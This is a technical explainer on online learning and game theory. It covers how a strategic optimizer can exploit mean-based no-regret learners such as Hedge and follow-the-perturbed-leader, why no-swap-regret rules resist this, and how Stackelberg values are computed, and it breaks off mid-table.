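# How strategic opponents exploit randomized no-regret learners, and which learning rules resist

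## Learners, optimizers and the two kinds of regret

A no-regret learning rule is a procedure for a player who faces the same choice repeatedly, with payoffs that keep changing and that the player cannot predict. Examples of such choices are a commuter's route each morning and a firm's bids for advertising slots throughout the day. The rule keeps a running total of the payoff each action has given, or would have given, and favours the actions with high totals. Over many rounds, the player's average payoff comes close to that of the best single action, or exceeds it. This holds for any sequence of payoffs, including one an opponent picks to harm the player. The idea goes back to Hannan in 1957. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes no regret as a lower bound on rationality, since a player who always made the best choice would satisfy it, but a simple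 program can too.

The guarantee covers only the player's own payoff, not the opponent's. An opponent who knows the player's learning rule can choose its moves to influence what the player does later. This steering works against some of the most common rules in some games, but not against rules that meet a stricter standard, no swap regret, at least in ordinary matrix games.

### A shop and a wholesaler

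Suppose a shop and a wholesaler each make a choice at the same time every week. The wholesaler sets a low or a high price for the week, and the shop places a large order, places a small one, or buys from a rival supplier. A payoff matrix lists what both players earn for every pair of choices, here with the shop's payoff first.

| | Large order | Small order | Rival supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 1, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
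| High price | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

(The rival's goods bring the shop nothing in a cheap week because competing shops then undercut it.)

A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over a player's actions. If the wholesaler sets its price by tossing a fair coin, a large order earns the shop 0.5 on average, a small order 0.45 and the rival's goods 0.25. The large order is then the shop's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff against that mixed strategy, and it earns the wholesaler 0.7 a week on average.

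Now let the two play for $T$ rounds. The shop is the learner, which follows a fixed learning rule fed with past payoffs. The wholesaler is the optimizer, which knows the rule and plans its whole sequence of prices to maximize its own total payoff. These names come from Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, who write $u_L(a,b)$ and $u_O(a,b)$ for the learner's and optimizer's payoffs when the optimizer plays $a$ and the learner plays $b$. An optimizer may choose all its moves before the first round or react to the learner as they play. The paper's proofs that an optimizer can earn a certain amount normally require only a plan made in advance. Its upper limits on those earnings also apply to optimizers that react.

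The kind of feedback the shop gets also matters. With full feedback, it learns after each week what all three orders would have paid, while with bandit feedback it learns only what the order it placed paid.

### External regret and swap regret

External regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same moves by the optimizer:

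$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t,b)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t,b_t).$$

Swap regret uses a more demanding comparison. Let $\pi$ be a substitution rule, which names a replacement for each action (possibly the action itself). Then

$$R_{\text{swap}} = \max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_L(a_t,\pi(b_t)) - u_L(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, give the example of an investor who finds that he should have bought Microsoft every time he bought IBM. Each action's replacement is chosen independently of the others, so swap regret can be calculated one action at a time. The gain for an action $b$ is how much more the best single action would have earned in the rounds in which the learner played $b$. Swap regret is the sum of these gains over all $b$.

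Four weeks of the shop's trade show how far apart the two measures can be.

| Week | Price | Shop's order | Shop earned | Large would have paid | Small would have paid | Rival would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Small | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | High | Rival | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Low | Small | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | High | Rival | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

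No single order would have beaten the shop's total of 2.0, so its external regret is zero. But in the two weeks when it placed a small order, a large one would have earned a total of 2.0 instead of 1.0. In the other two weeks, no other order would have earned more. Its swap regret over the four weeks is therefore 1.0. If the pattern continues, swap regret grows by an average of a quarter of a unit per week, while external regret returns to zero every second week.

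This is because a single action has to do well in both cheap and expensive weeks, and the shop had told them apart. Hartline relays an intuition from Camara and co-authors that a learner who plays different actions in different rounds reveals some information about which rounds are which, and that low swap regret requires the learner to have made full use of that information. The shop made good use of it only in expensive weeks. Hartline also gives an example from a variant of rock-paper-scissors, in which play alternates between scissors against paper and paper against scissors. A player's wins and losses cancel, and no fixed gesture would have done better than break even. But each time the player showed paper and lost to scissors, rock would have won.

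An example like this needs at least three actions. Deng and colleagues point out that with two, the only substitution rules that change anything are "always the first", "always the second" and "exchange the two". The gain from exchanging is the sum of the gains from the other two rules, so it cannot be positive unless at least one of them is.

A rule is no-regret if its expected external regret is sublinear in $T$ (written $o(T)$), so that regret per round goes to zero as the game gets longer. It is no-swap-regret if the same is true of its expected swap regret. Replacing every action with one fixed action $b$ is a substitution rule, so swap regret is never below external regret, and every no-swap-regret rule is also no-regret. A related measure, internal regret, allows the learner to replace only one action with one other. Blum and Mansour note that swap regret can be as large as internal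 regret times the number of actions.

Both regret formulas hold the optimizer's moves $a_t$ fixed. In the table, "always order large" scores 2.0 on the assumption that the wholesaler would have charged the same prices anyway. But a wholesaler that saw the shop order large every week might well have charged the high price every week. Holding the moves fixed is harmless if they come from something like the weather, which does not react to the learner, but less obviously harmless if the opponent plans ahead.

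### Why the learner has to randomize

The simplest learning rule is follow-the-leader, which plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Hartline notes that it is optimal when each round's payoffs are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. But every deterministic rule, including this one, fails completely against an adversary who knows the rule, because the adversary can compute the next action before the learner plays it. The adversary can then assign a payoff of 0 to that action and 1 to all the others, so the learner's total after $T$ rounds is 0. With $K$ actions, the learner chose at least one of them in at most $T/K$ rounds, and playing that action in every round would have earned at least $T(1-1/K)$. The learner's regret is therefore at least 1/2 per round with two actions and 2/3 with three.

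This kind of adversary sets payoffs freely and wants only to hurt the learner, while an optimizer has to choose a row of a payoff matrix and wants to earn something itself. In matching pennies, where the learner wins a unit if two coins match and the optimizer wins it if they differ, the adversary and the optimizer act the same way, and a deterministic learner loses every round. But the wholesaler above has no price at which the order it expects pays 0 and both others pay 1. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee for deterministic rules, but it doesn't show that they lose money to an optimizer in every game.

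If the learner draws its action at random, the adversary may know the probabilities but not which action is drawn. If the adversary penalizes the most likely action, the learner's expected loss from that penalty is only proportional to the action's probability.

### Hedge

Hedge, also called multiplicative weights or exponential weights, turns cumulative payoffs into probabilities. Write $U_{t-1}(b)$ for what action $b$ would have earned in total before round $t$. In round $t$ the rule

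1. gives each action the weight $\exp(\eta\,U_{t-1}(b))$, the form that *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) uses,
2. divides each weight by the sum of all the weights to get probabilities, and draws an action from them,
3. observes the payoff of every action and adds it to that action's total.

The step size $\eta$ sets how strongly the rule reacts. After the shop's first two weeks, the totals are 1.0 for large orders, 0.9 for small ones and 0.5 for the rival. With $\eta = 1$, the probabilities for week 3 are about 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. With $\eta = 10$, they are about 0.73, 0.27 and less than 0.01.

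The regret bound has a short proof, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets out in terms of losses. Define the loss of an action as 1 minus its payoff, with payoffs between 0 and 1. This leaves the probabilities unchanged. Give each action the weight $\exp(-\eta \times \text{cumulative loss})$, so that the sum of weights starts at $K$. In each round the sum is multiplied by at most $\exp(-\eta\,\bar\ell_t + \eta^2/2)$, where $\bar\ell_t$ is the learner's expected loss in that round. So large expected losses force the sum down. But the sum can never fall below the weight of the best action, which is $\exp(-\eta L^*)$ if $L^*$ is that action's total loss. Putting the two facts together and taking logarithms gives

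$$\sum_{t}\bar\ell_t - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

A small step size makes the first term large because the rule is slow to find the good action, and a large step size makes the second term large because the rule overreacts to each round. Choosing $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/T}$ balances the two terms and keeps expected regret to at most $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits Freund and Schapire with a bound half that size, $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$, for $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the smaller bound is about 74 units, or less than 0.01 units per round.

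No rule has worst-case regret of lower order than $\sqrt{T\log K}$, as *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) restates. To see why with two actions, suppose a fair coin decides in each round which one pays 1 and which pays 0. Every rule then has an expected total payoff of $T/2$, but by luck one of the actions will usually finish ahead of $T/2$ by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$. A learner who doesn't know $T$ in advance can still keep regret at order $\sqrt{T\log K}$ by shrinking the step size over time.

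Under bandit feedback, EXP3 usually replaces Hedge. It runs Hedge on payoff estimates, dividing the observed payoff by the probability with which it played that action and assigning zero to the other actions. The version for losses in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) has expected regret of at most $2\sqrt{TK\log K}$, roughly $\sqrt{K}$ times the bound for Hedge with full feedback.

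### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

Follow-the-perturbed-leader improves follow-the-leader by adding random noise to each action's total before picking the action with the highest result. Hannan proposed it, but according to the textbook just named, researchers in learning overlooked this early work for many years, until Kalai and Vempala took up the method.

Hartline's version follows Kalai and Vempala. For each action, the learner tosses a coin that lands heads with a small probability $\varepsilon$ until the first head, then adds the number of tails to the action's total payoff. With $\varepsilon=\sqrt{(1+\ln K)/T}$ and payoffs between 0 and 1, expected regret is at most $2\sqrt{T(1+\ln K)}$, the same order as for Hedge.

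The proof compares the learner with an imaginary one who adds the coming round's payoffs to the totals before choosing. The imaginary learner can fall behind the best single action only because of the noise, and on average by at most $(1+\ln K)/\varepsilon$, the expected size of the largest perturbation. (Exponentially distributed noise behaves similarly. *Prediction with Expert Advice by Following the Perturbed Leader for General Weights* contains a proof that the largest of $K$ unit exponential variables is at most $1+\ln K$ on average.) The real learner chooses the same action as the imaginary one with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, because the noise usually puts the leading action more than one unit ahead, and a single round cannot close that gap.

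A learner in a game should draw fresh noise in every round. A single draw before the first round is enough if the opponent has fixed its moves in advance, but Hartline recommends a fresh draw each round against an opponent who reacts. *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation* (2013) adds that with a single draw, the expected regret is still of the best order, but the actual regret varies much more and can be large with fairly high probability.

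Follow-the-perturbed-leader chooses actions with exactly the same probabilities as Hedge if its noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest of many random values.

### Where the question came from

The question of how to play against such a learner came out of online advertising. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) starts from the search engine's auction for advertising slots. Search engines don't generally publish how they set their reserve prices, the lowest bids they will accept. Even when a new company is the only bidder for its own name, the seller may adjust the reserve based on the company's past bids. Bidders can't realistically work out the ideal bid under these conditions, and an earlier study of Bing by Nekipelov and co-authors had found their behaviour largely consistent with no-regret learning.

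Braverman and colleagues studied how much a seller can earn from repeated sales to a buyer who simply runs a no-regret rule. They say they were the first to do so; earlier work had mostly assumed a buyer who reasons fully about how today's bid will affect tomorrow's price. They found that a seller can take almost all of the buyer's expected value if the buyer uses any mean-based rule, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Hedge and follow-the-perturbed-leader are both mean-based.

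Deng and colleagues then studied the same question in general matrix games, without the auction or the buyer's private valuation. They compare the optimizer's earnings with the Stackelberg value, which is the most the optimizer can earn per round by publicly committing to one mixed strategy and letting the learner best respond. In the shop example, the wholesaler could announce a fixed mixture of prices and keep to it. It could instead charge the low price for months, until the shop's totals strongly favor large orders, and then charge the high price until they no longer do. Whether the second plan earns more depends on the game and on the shop's learning rule. Anyone choosing a rule therefore needs to consider whether an opponent who knows it can earn more against it than against a player who simply best responds.

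## Finding the Stackelberg value and ruling out the safe games

To judge whether an optimizer is exploiting a learning rule, we need to compute the Stackelberg value. This is difficult because the learner's best response jumps from one action to another as the optimizer changes its mixed strategy, and the optimizer's payoff jumps with it. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a method that avoids these jumps by considering the learner's actions one at a time.

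For each learner action $b^*$, find the most the optimizer can earn with a mixed strategy $\alpha$ to which $b^*$ is a best response. This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_a \alpha_a\,u_O(a,b^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \alpha_a\big[u_L(a,b^*)-u_L(a,b)\big]\ge 0\ \text{ for every } b,$$

where the probabilities $\alpha_a$ are non-negative and sum to 1. If no mixed strategy makes $b^*$ a best response, the program has no solution and drops out. The largest of the remaining maxima is the Stackelberg value $V$. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game, whereas nobody knows a method that fast for finding a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other).

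In the game between the shop and the wholesaler, let $h$ be the probability of a high price. The shop then earns, on average, $1-h$ from a large order, $0.5-0.1h$ from a small one, and $0.5h$ from the rival's goods.

| Shop's order | Best response when | Wholesaler earns | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $h\le 5/9$ | $0.4+0.6h$ | 0.733 |
| Small | $5/9\le h\le 5/6$ | $0.2+0.3h$ | 0.45 |
| Rival | $h\ge 5/6$ | 0 | 0 |

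So $V$ is about 0.733, and the wholesaler reaches it by charging the high price with probability 5/9. Committing to the low price would earn only 0.4, and committing to the high price would earn nothing because the shop would go to the rival. The wholesaler also earns nothing in any Nash equilibrium of the one-week game, because the high price is more profitable whenever the shop might order, and the shop doesn't order when the high price is certain.

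The Stackelberg value is at least what the optimizer earns in any Nash equilibrium. As Conitzer explains, the optimizer could commit to its equilibrium strategy, and every action the learner plays in that equilibrium would still be a best response. Since the learner breaks ties in the optimizer's favor, the optimizer would earn at least its equilibrium payoff.

### The three-action game

Deng and colleagues use the following game to show what an optimizer can gain by steering. The learner's payoff comes first, as in the shop's table. Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, say 0.1, that replaces a quantity in their version that depends on the learner's rule.

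| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | $\varepsilon$, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The optimizer chooses the row. If it plays Top with probability $p$, the learner expects $(1+\varepsilon)p-1$ from Left, $1-2p$ from Mid and 0 from Right. The three linear programs then have these solutions:

| Learner's action | Best response when | Optimizer earns | Maximum |
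|---|---|---|---|
| Left | $p\ge 1/(1+\varepsilon)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Mid | $p\le 1/2$ | −2 | −2 |
| Right | $1/2\le p\le 1/(1+\varepsilon)$ | $2-4p$ | 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The only cell the optimizer wants is Bottom and Right, which pays it 2. But a best-responding learner plays Right only if Top is at least as likely as Bottom, and then the optimizer loses 2 at least as often as it wins 2.

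Two different commitments earn the optimizer the Stackelberg value of 0. Deng and colleagues use an even mixture of Top and Bottom, to which the learner responds with Right. This relies on the learner breaking a tie in the optimizer's favor, because Mid is just as good for the learner, and the optimizer would lose 2 per round if the learner chose it. Playing Top in every round also earns 0 and doesn't depend on a tie, because the learner then strictly prefers Left.

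### What every no-regret learner concedes

Ties like this are common because, as Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar point out in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), the best commitment generally lies at a corner of the region where the desired action is a best response. They define the Stackelberg value by breaking ties in the optimizer's favor, but don't assume that the learner will do the same. At $h=5/9$, for example, the shop earns the same from large and small orders. If it placed only small orders, it would have no regret on average, and the wholesaler would get half of what it expected.

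The optimizer can deal with this by changing its commitment slightly, so that the desired response becomes strictly best for the learner. Deng and colleagues use such a change to prove that an optimizer facing any no-regret learner can earn as close to $V$ per round as it likes, up to a sublinear loss.

The proof goes as follows. Let $\alpha$ be the best commitment and $b$ the response the optimizer wants. Suppose that some other mixed strategy $\alpha'$ makes $b$ better for the learner than every alternative, by at least $\kappa>0$. In every round the optimizer plays

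$$\alpha^*=(1-\delta)\,\alpha+\delta\,\alpha'$$

for a small $\delta$. Under $\alpha$ the action $b$ is at least as good as the alternatives, so under $\alpha^*$ it is better by at least $\delta\kappa$. Each round in which the learner plays something else therefore adds at least $\delta\kappa$ to its expected regret. If that regret is at most $R_T$, the learner plays other actions in at most $R_T/(\delta\kappa)$ rounds on average. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the tilt costs the optimizer at most $2\delta$ per round, and each wrong response costs it at most 2. Its expected total is therefore at least

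$$(V-2\delta)\,T-\frac{2R_T}{\delta\kappa}.$$

For any fixed $\delta$ the last term is sublinear, and $\delta$ can be as small as the optimizer likes.

To guarantee that $\alpha'$ exists, Deng and colleagues assume that the learner has no weakly dominated action. An action is weakly dominated in their sense if some mixture of the other actions does at least as well against everything the optimizer can play. If $b$ is not weakly dominated, Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, shows that there is an $\alpha'$ against which $b$ is strictly best. The proof uses the assumption only for the action that the optimizer wants to induce.

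Without this assumption, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the shop can place its large orders by phone or through a website. The shop is indifferent between the two, but the wholesaler pays a commission on website orders. The Stackelberg value is calculated as if the shop phones. But no mixture of prices makes phoning strictly better for the shop, and a shop that always used the website would have no more regret than one that always phoned. An exact duplicate like this counts as weakly dominated here, although many textbook definitions also require the other action to be strictly better somewhere. The three-action game meets the assumption because each column is the strict best response to some mixture of Top and Bottom.

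A small tilt loses the optimizer little per round, but it also gives the learner little reason to choose the desired action. Setting $\delta=\sqrt{R_T/(\kappa T)}$ balances the loss from the tilt against the loss from rounds in which the learner chooses another action, and leaves the optimizer at most $4\sqrt{R_T/(\kappa T)}$ short of $V$ per round. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) proves a bound of the same order, $\sqrt{R_T/T}$, for a wider class of problems. The optimizer there plays one fixed strategy and needs to know the learner's regret bound but not its learning rule.

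Suppose the shop in the shop game runs Hedge for 10,000 rounds, with regret of at most about 74 units. At $h=0.55$ the wholesaler would earn 0.73 per round from large orders, but the shop would earn only 0.005 more from a large order than from a small one, so the regret bound would allow it to place small orders in all 10,000 rounds. With a fair coin the difference is 0.05, so the shop can place at most about 1,480 small orders, each of which reduces the wholesaler's earnings by 0.35. The wholesaler is then guaranteed about 0.65 per round, which is close to the best any tilt can guarantee here. With a million rounds, the wholesaler could move to $h\approx0.53$ and be guaranteed about 0.71.

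The square root arises because, as Lin and Chen explain, a learner whose average shortfall is $r$ might, with probability $\sqrt r$, play an action that is worse by $\sqrt r$. This lowers the learner's payoff by only $r$ on average but may lower the optimizer's by an amount of order $\sqrt r$. They also give an example in which the optimizer can't avoid a loss of this order, even if it adapts its play. The example comes from Bayesian persuasion, where the optimizer sees some fact that the learner doesn't and decides how much to reveal.

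The guarantee also covers no-swap-regret rules, since these are no-regret. A learner therefore can't hold the optimizer much below $V$ in the long run by choosing a better no-regret rule. A wholesaler that averages 0.73 against the shop has not exploited the shop's learning rule, because it could have earned the same from a shop that best responds to announced odds.

### Constant-sum games and learners with two actions

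So far, the optimizer has played the same mixed strategy in every round. Lin and Chen point out that if the optimizer changes its strategy over time, a learner with low external regret may not be close to best responding to the optimizer's average strategy. This gives the optimizer a chance to earn more than $V$. Deng and colleagues identify two kinds of game in which the optimizer can gain at most a sublinear amount by changing its strategy, whichever no-regret rule the learner uses.

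In a constant-sum game the two payoffs add up to the same number $C$ in every cell. Let $\hat\alpha$ be the mixed strategy that plays each of the optimizer's actions as often as the optimizer actually played it over the $T$ rounds. Because the learner has no regret, its expected total is at least that of the best single action against $\hat\alpha$, minus $o(T)$. The optimizer gets whatever is left of $CT$, so its total is at most

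$$T\,\min_b u_O(\hat\alpha,b)+o(T)\;\le\;T\,\max_\alpha\min_b u_O(\alpha,b)+o(T)\;=\;VT+o(T).$$

The last equality holds because, in a constant-sum game, the learner's best response to a commitment is also the worst response for the optimizer. This argument holds for any order of the optimizer's actions, so steering gains the optimizer at most an amount sublinear in $T$.

The argument still works if the optimizer's payoff is a constant minus a fixed positive multiple of the learner's, so the two payoffs don't have to be in the same units. Two firms competing for a fixed number of customers would meet this condition even if each customer were worth twice as much to one firm as to the other. They wouldn't meet it if some outcomes, such as a price war, were bad for both.

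The other safe case is a learner with only two actions, whatever the payoffs. It is safe because every no-regret rule with two actions is also a no-swap-regret rule. The gain from exchanging the two actions is the sum of the gains from switching to each fixed action, so if expected external regret is at most $R_T$, the expected gain from the exchange is at most $2R_T$.

It remains to see why low swap regret keeps the optimizer near $V$. Conitzer describes a way of combining the separate linear programs into one, whose variables are the probabilities $q(a,b)$ of each pair of actions:

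$$\max_q \sum_{a,b} q(a,b)\,u_O(a,b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a q(a,b)\big[u_L(a,b)-u_L(a,b')\big]\ge 0\ \text{ for all } b,b'.$$

Its maximum is again $V$. *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games* (2024) observes that the constraints amount to a separate no-regret condition for each of the learner's actions. Let $q(a,b)$ be the share of rounds in which the players played $a$ and $b$. If the learner has zero swap regret, these shares satisfy every constraint, so the optimizer's average payoff can't exceed $V$. If swap regret is small but not zero, the constraints loosen slightly, and the optimizer can exceed $V$ by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the swap regret does.

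The separate programs are usually more informative for finding $V$ in a particular game, because they also give the best commitment for inducing each of the learner's actions.

The two quick tests are counting the learner's actions and checking whether one player's gain is always the other's loss. Neither test shows that the shop game or the three-action game is safe. In the three-action game, the payoffs add up to $\varepsilon$ in one cell and to 2 in another, and the optimizer can earn much more than 0 per round against a mean-based learner. But a game can fail both tests and still be safe. For example, an optimizer that earns the same in every cell gains nothing by steering the learner.

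### More than one learner

With two or more learners, the optimizer may not be able to secure the Stackelberg value. The usual definition of that value for this case assumes that the learners see the optimizer's commitment and then play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives simple games in which no-regret learners don't play such an equilibrium.

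In one of them, two learners each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The optimizer has only one action, so it can't influence them. It earns 1 if both choose B, −1 if the first learner chooses B and the second A, and 0 otherwise. Its Stackelberg value is 1, from the equilibrium in which both learners choose B. But D'Andrea constructs no-regret rules under which both learners always choose A, since neither would gain by switching alone. The optimizer then earns 0.

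This value assumes that the learners pick the equilibrium that suits the optimizer. D'Andrea's other example avoids that assumption by changing the optimizer's payoffs. The optimizer now earns 0 whenever the learners match, 1 if the first chooses A and the second B, and −1 if the first chooses B and the second A. Every Nash equilibrium between the learners gives the optimizer 0, so even the most pessimistic Stackelberg value is 0. But the learners repeat a cycle of three rounds: both A, both B, then B against A. The optimizer averages −1/3. Neither learner has any regret, and neither would gain by swapping one action for the other. For instance, the first learner plays B twice in each cycle and matches once, and playing A in those two rounds would also have matched once.

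The learners here reach a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that a player who is told only its own action can't gain by deviating from it. Learners with no internal regret approach the set of such equilibria, but not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. D'Andrea therefore defines the correlated Stackelberg value as the most the optimizer can earn by committing to a mixed strategy if the learners then settle on the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the optimizer. This value is 0 in the first example and −1/3 in the second, the same amounts the optimizer received.

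D'Andrea proves that if every learner has no internal regret, an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value per round by playing a fixed mixed strategy for long enough. If the learners have only low external regret, they can settle on a wider range of outcomes. The optimizer can then count only on its payoff from the worst of them, which may be even lower.

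## Checking whether a randomized rule follows past averages

If a game isn't constant-sum and the learner has three or more actions, the optimizer's earnings can depend on which no-regret rule the learner uses. Braverman et al. and Deng et al. showed how to exploit certain no-regret rules, all of which choose actions by their average payoff so far. An optimizer that tracks these averages can predict the learner's next action fairly well, and it can change the averages through its own moves.

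### The test

As before, $U_{t-1}(b)$ is what action $b$ would have earned in total before round $t$, with payoffs between 0 and 1. A rule is $\gamma$-mean-based if, in every round and for every pair of actions $b$ and $b'$,

$$U_{t-1}(b) < U_{t-1}(b')-\gamma T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[b_t=b]\le\gamma .$$

A rule is mean-based if, for some $\gamma$ that goes to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, it gives probability at most $\gamma$ to any action whose total past reward is more than $\gamma T$ below another's. With $T=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.05$, an action more than 500 units behind another can have a probability of at most 5%.

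The condition doesn't restrict how the rule chooses among actions whose totals are close, so passing the test doesn't make a rule no-regret. Follow-the-leader passes with $\gamma=0$ because it never plays an action that is behind, but an adversary can force it to have linear regret. In *Mean-based algorithms*, Durmann and Kleber (2026) conclude that neither property implies the other.

Definitions differ in whether they include the payoffs of the round about to be played. Braverman and colleagues include them, whereas Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, stop at the previous round, as the formula above does. One round can change a gap by at most one unit, and Durmann and Kleber show that a rule that passes either version also passes the other with a slightly different $\gamma$. For learners who don't know $T$, they also give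 a version that compares average payoffs up to round $t$ and uses a threshold $\gamma_t$ that shrinks over time.

### Hedge

Under Hedge, the ratio of a trailing action's probability to the leader's is $\exp(-\eta\times\text{gap})$. The leader's probability is at most 1, so the trailing action's probability is at most this ratio.

For $K=3$ and $T=10{,}000$, the step size Braverman and colleagues use is $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/T}\approx0.0105$. An action 500 units behind then has a probability of at most $\exp(-5.24)\approx0.5\%$, well under the 5% limit for $\gamma=0.05$.

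The smallest $\gamma$ that this bound supports solves $\exp(-\eta\gamma T)=\gamma$, which gives about 0.033 here. So an action about 330 units behind has a probability of at most 3.3%. With a million rounds and the step size retuned, $\gamma$ falls to about 0.005. The threshold rises to about 5,000 units, but that is a much smaller share of the game. The general formula in Braverman and colleagues' proof, $\gamma=2\ln(\eta T)/(\eta T)$, is looser and gives 0.089 for 10,000 rounds.

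Hedge passes the test with any fixed step size $\eta$ for which $\eta T$ grows without limit. It would fail with a very small step size such as $\eta=1/T$, because no action would ever be more than $e\approx2.7$ times as likely as another. But it would then keep playing a bad action in a constant share of rounds, so its regret would be linear.

### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

Suppose follow-the-perturbed-leader adds fresh exponential noise with rate $\varepsilon=\sqrt{(1+\ln K)/T}\approx0.0145$, so that the average noise is about 69 units. An action 500 units behind can win only if its noise exceeds the leader's by more than 500. The chance that it has the larger noise at all is 1/2. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the excess then follows the same exponential distribution. The probability is therefore at most

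$$\tfrac12\exp(-0.0145\times500)\approx0.00036,$$

or about 0.04%. A third action can only reduce it, by sometimes winning instead.

| Rule ($K=3$, $T=10{,}000$) | Parameter | Action 500 behind | Smallest $\gamma$ from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | $\eta\approx0.0105$ | at most 0.5% | 0.033 |
| Follow-the-perturbed-leader, exponential noise | $\varepsilon\approx0.0145$ | at most 0.04% | 0.022 |

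Most of the difference comes from the parameters. With a rate of 0.0105, the perturbed leader would play the trailing action with probability up to 0.26%, half of Hedge's figure. The exact shape of the noise matters little for the test. A rule with any fresh noise passes if the noise is usually small compared with $T$, because it then rarely closes a gap of $\gamma T$.

To see why Gumbel noise makes the two rules identical, imagine that each action $b$ has an alarm clock that rings after a random time $X_b\exp(-\eta U_{t-1}(b))$, where the $X_b$ are independent exponential variables with mean 1. An action with a high total tends to ring early. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

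$$\frac{\exp(\eta U_{t-1}(b))}{\sum_{b'}\exp(\eta U_{t-1}(b'))}.$$

This is Hedge's probability. The clock that rings first also has the largest value of $\eta U_{t-1}(b)-\ln X_b$, where $-\ln X_b$ has a Gumbel distribution. Playing its action is therefore the same as adding Gumbel noise, divided by $\eta$, to each action's total and choosing the action with the largest sum. If the learner draws new noise each round, an opponent can't distinguish this rule from Hedge and can gain as much by steering either one.

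### EXP3 and bandit feedback

A learner with bandit feedback doesn't observe the true totals, so it could mistakenly play an action whose total is behind. Braverman and colleagues prove that EXP3 still follows past averages if it plays every action with probability at least $T^{-1/4}$. Its estimate of each payoff is correct on average, and the minimum probability keeps any single estimate from being very large. With high probability, the estimated totals therefore stay close enough to the true totals that the learner follows both.

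The proof gives $\gamma=2(2\sqrt2+1)\,T^{-1/4}\ln T$, which goes to zero very slowly. A $\gamma$ of 1 or more rules nothing out, and $\gamma$ is about 7 at 10,000 rounds and falls below 1 only after more than 500 million. The bound is conservative. At 10,000 rounds, the proof allows for an error of about 4,300 units in an estimated total, although the standard deviation of that error is at most 300. But even perfect estimates couldn't bring $\gamma$ below 0.1 at 10,000 rounds, because the learner plays every action at least 10% of the time.

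Durmann and Kleber prove that EXP3 is mean-based when the horizon is unknown if its step size and exploration rate both shrink more slowly than $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$. A common choice sets both at about $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$, just outside the range the proof covers, and they list that version only as "maybe" mean-based. They also show that EXP3 with step size $t^{-1/3}$ and exploration rate $t^{-1/4}$ is mean-based and no-regret.

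Durmann and Kleber also prove that under bandit feedback with an unknown horizon, no rule can have $\gamma_t$ shrink faster than about $1/\sqrt t$. A learner that almost never tries a poor action may fail to detect when that action becomes the best one. This limit doesn't apply with full feedback.

### Regularized leaders

Follow-the-regularized-leader is a family of rules that includes Hedge. In each round the learner chooses the probabilities $y$ that maximize

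$$\eta\sum_b y_b\,U_{t-1}(b)-\sum_b\theta(y_b),$$

where $\theta$ is a convex function called the regularizer. The first term favors actions with high totals, and the second discourages the learner from putting all its probability on one of them. Hedge is the case $\theta(u)=u\ln u$, known as negative entropy.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis test these rules by asking what happens if the learner moves a little probability from a trailing action to the leader. Per unit of probability moved, the first term rises by $\eta$ times the gap, and the regularizer costs the difference between $\theta'$ at the leader's probability and $\theta'$ at the trailing action's. At the maximum, the move can't be worthwhile. It follows that if one action leads a group of others by more than

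$$\frac{\theta'(1-\rho)-\theta'(\rho/K)}{\eta},$$

then the whole group has a probability of at most $\rho$ (for $\rho<1/2$). The threshold depends mainly on how steep $\theta$ is near zero.

If the number of actions is fixed, this formula shows that all four regularizers in the table below pass whenever $\eta T$ grows without limit. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis need stronger conditions for their theorem on how hard it is to compute a good steering plan, because the number of actions in their games grows with $T$. They set the step size to $\eta=T^{-(1-\alpha)}$, allow up to $T^\beta$ actions, and require the threshold to be of lower order than $T^{1-\zeta}$ for a chosen $\zeta>0$.

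| Regularizer | $\theta(u)$ | Each action's probability if two of three are 500 behind, $\eta=0.0105$ | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy (Hedge) | $u\ln u$ | 0.5% | $\zeta<\alpha$ |
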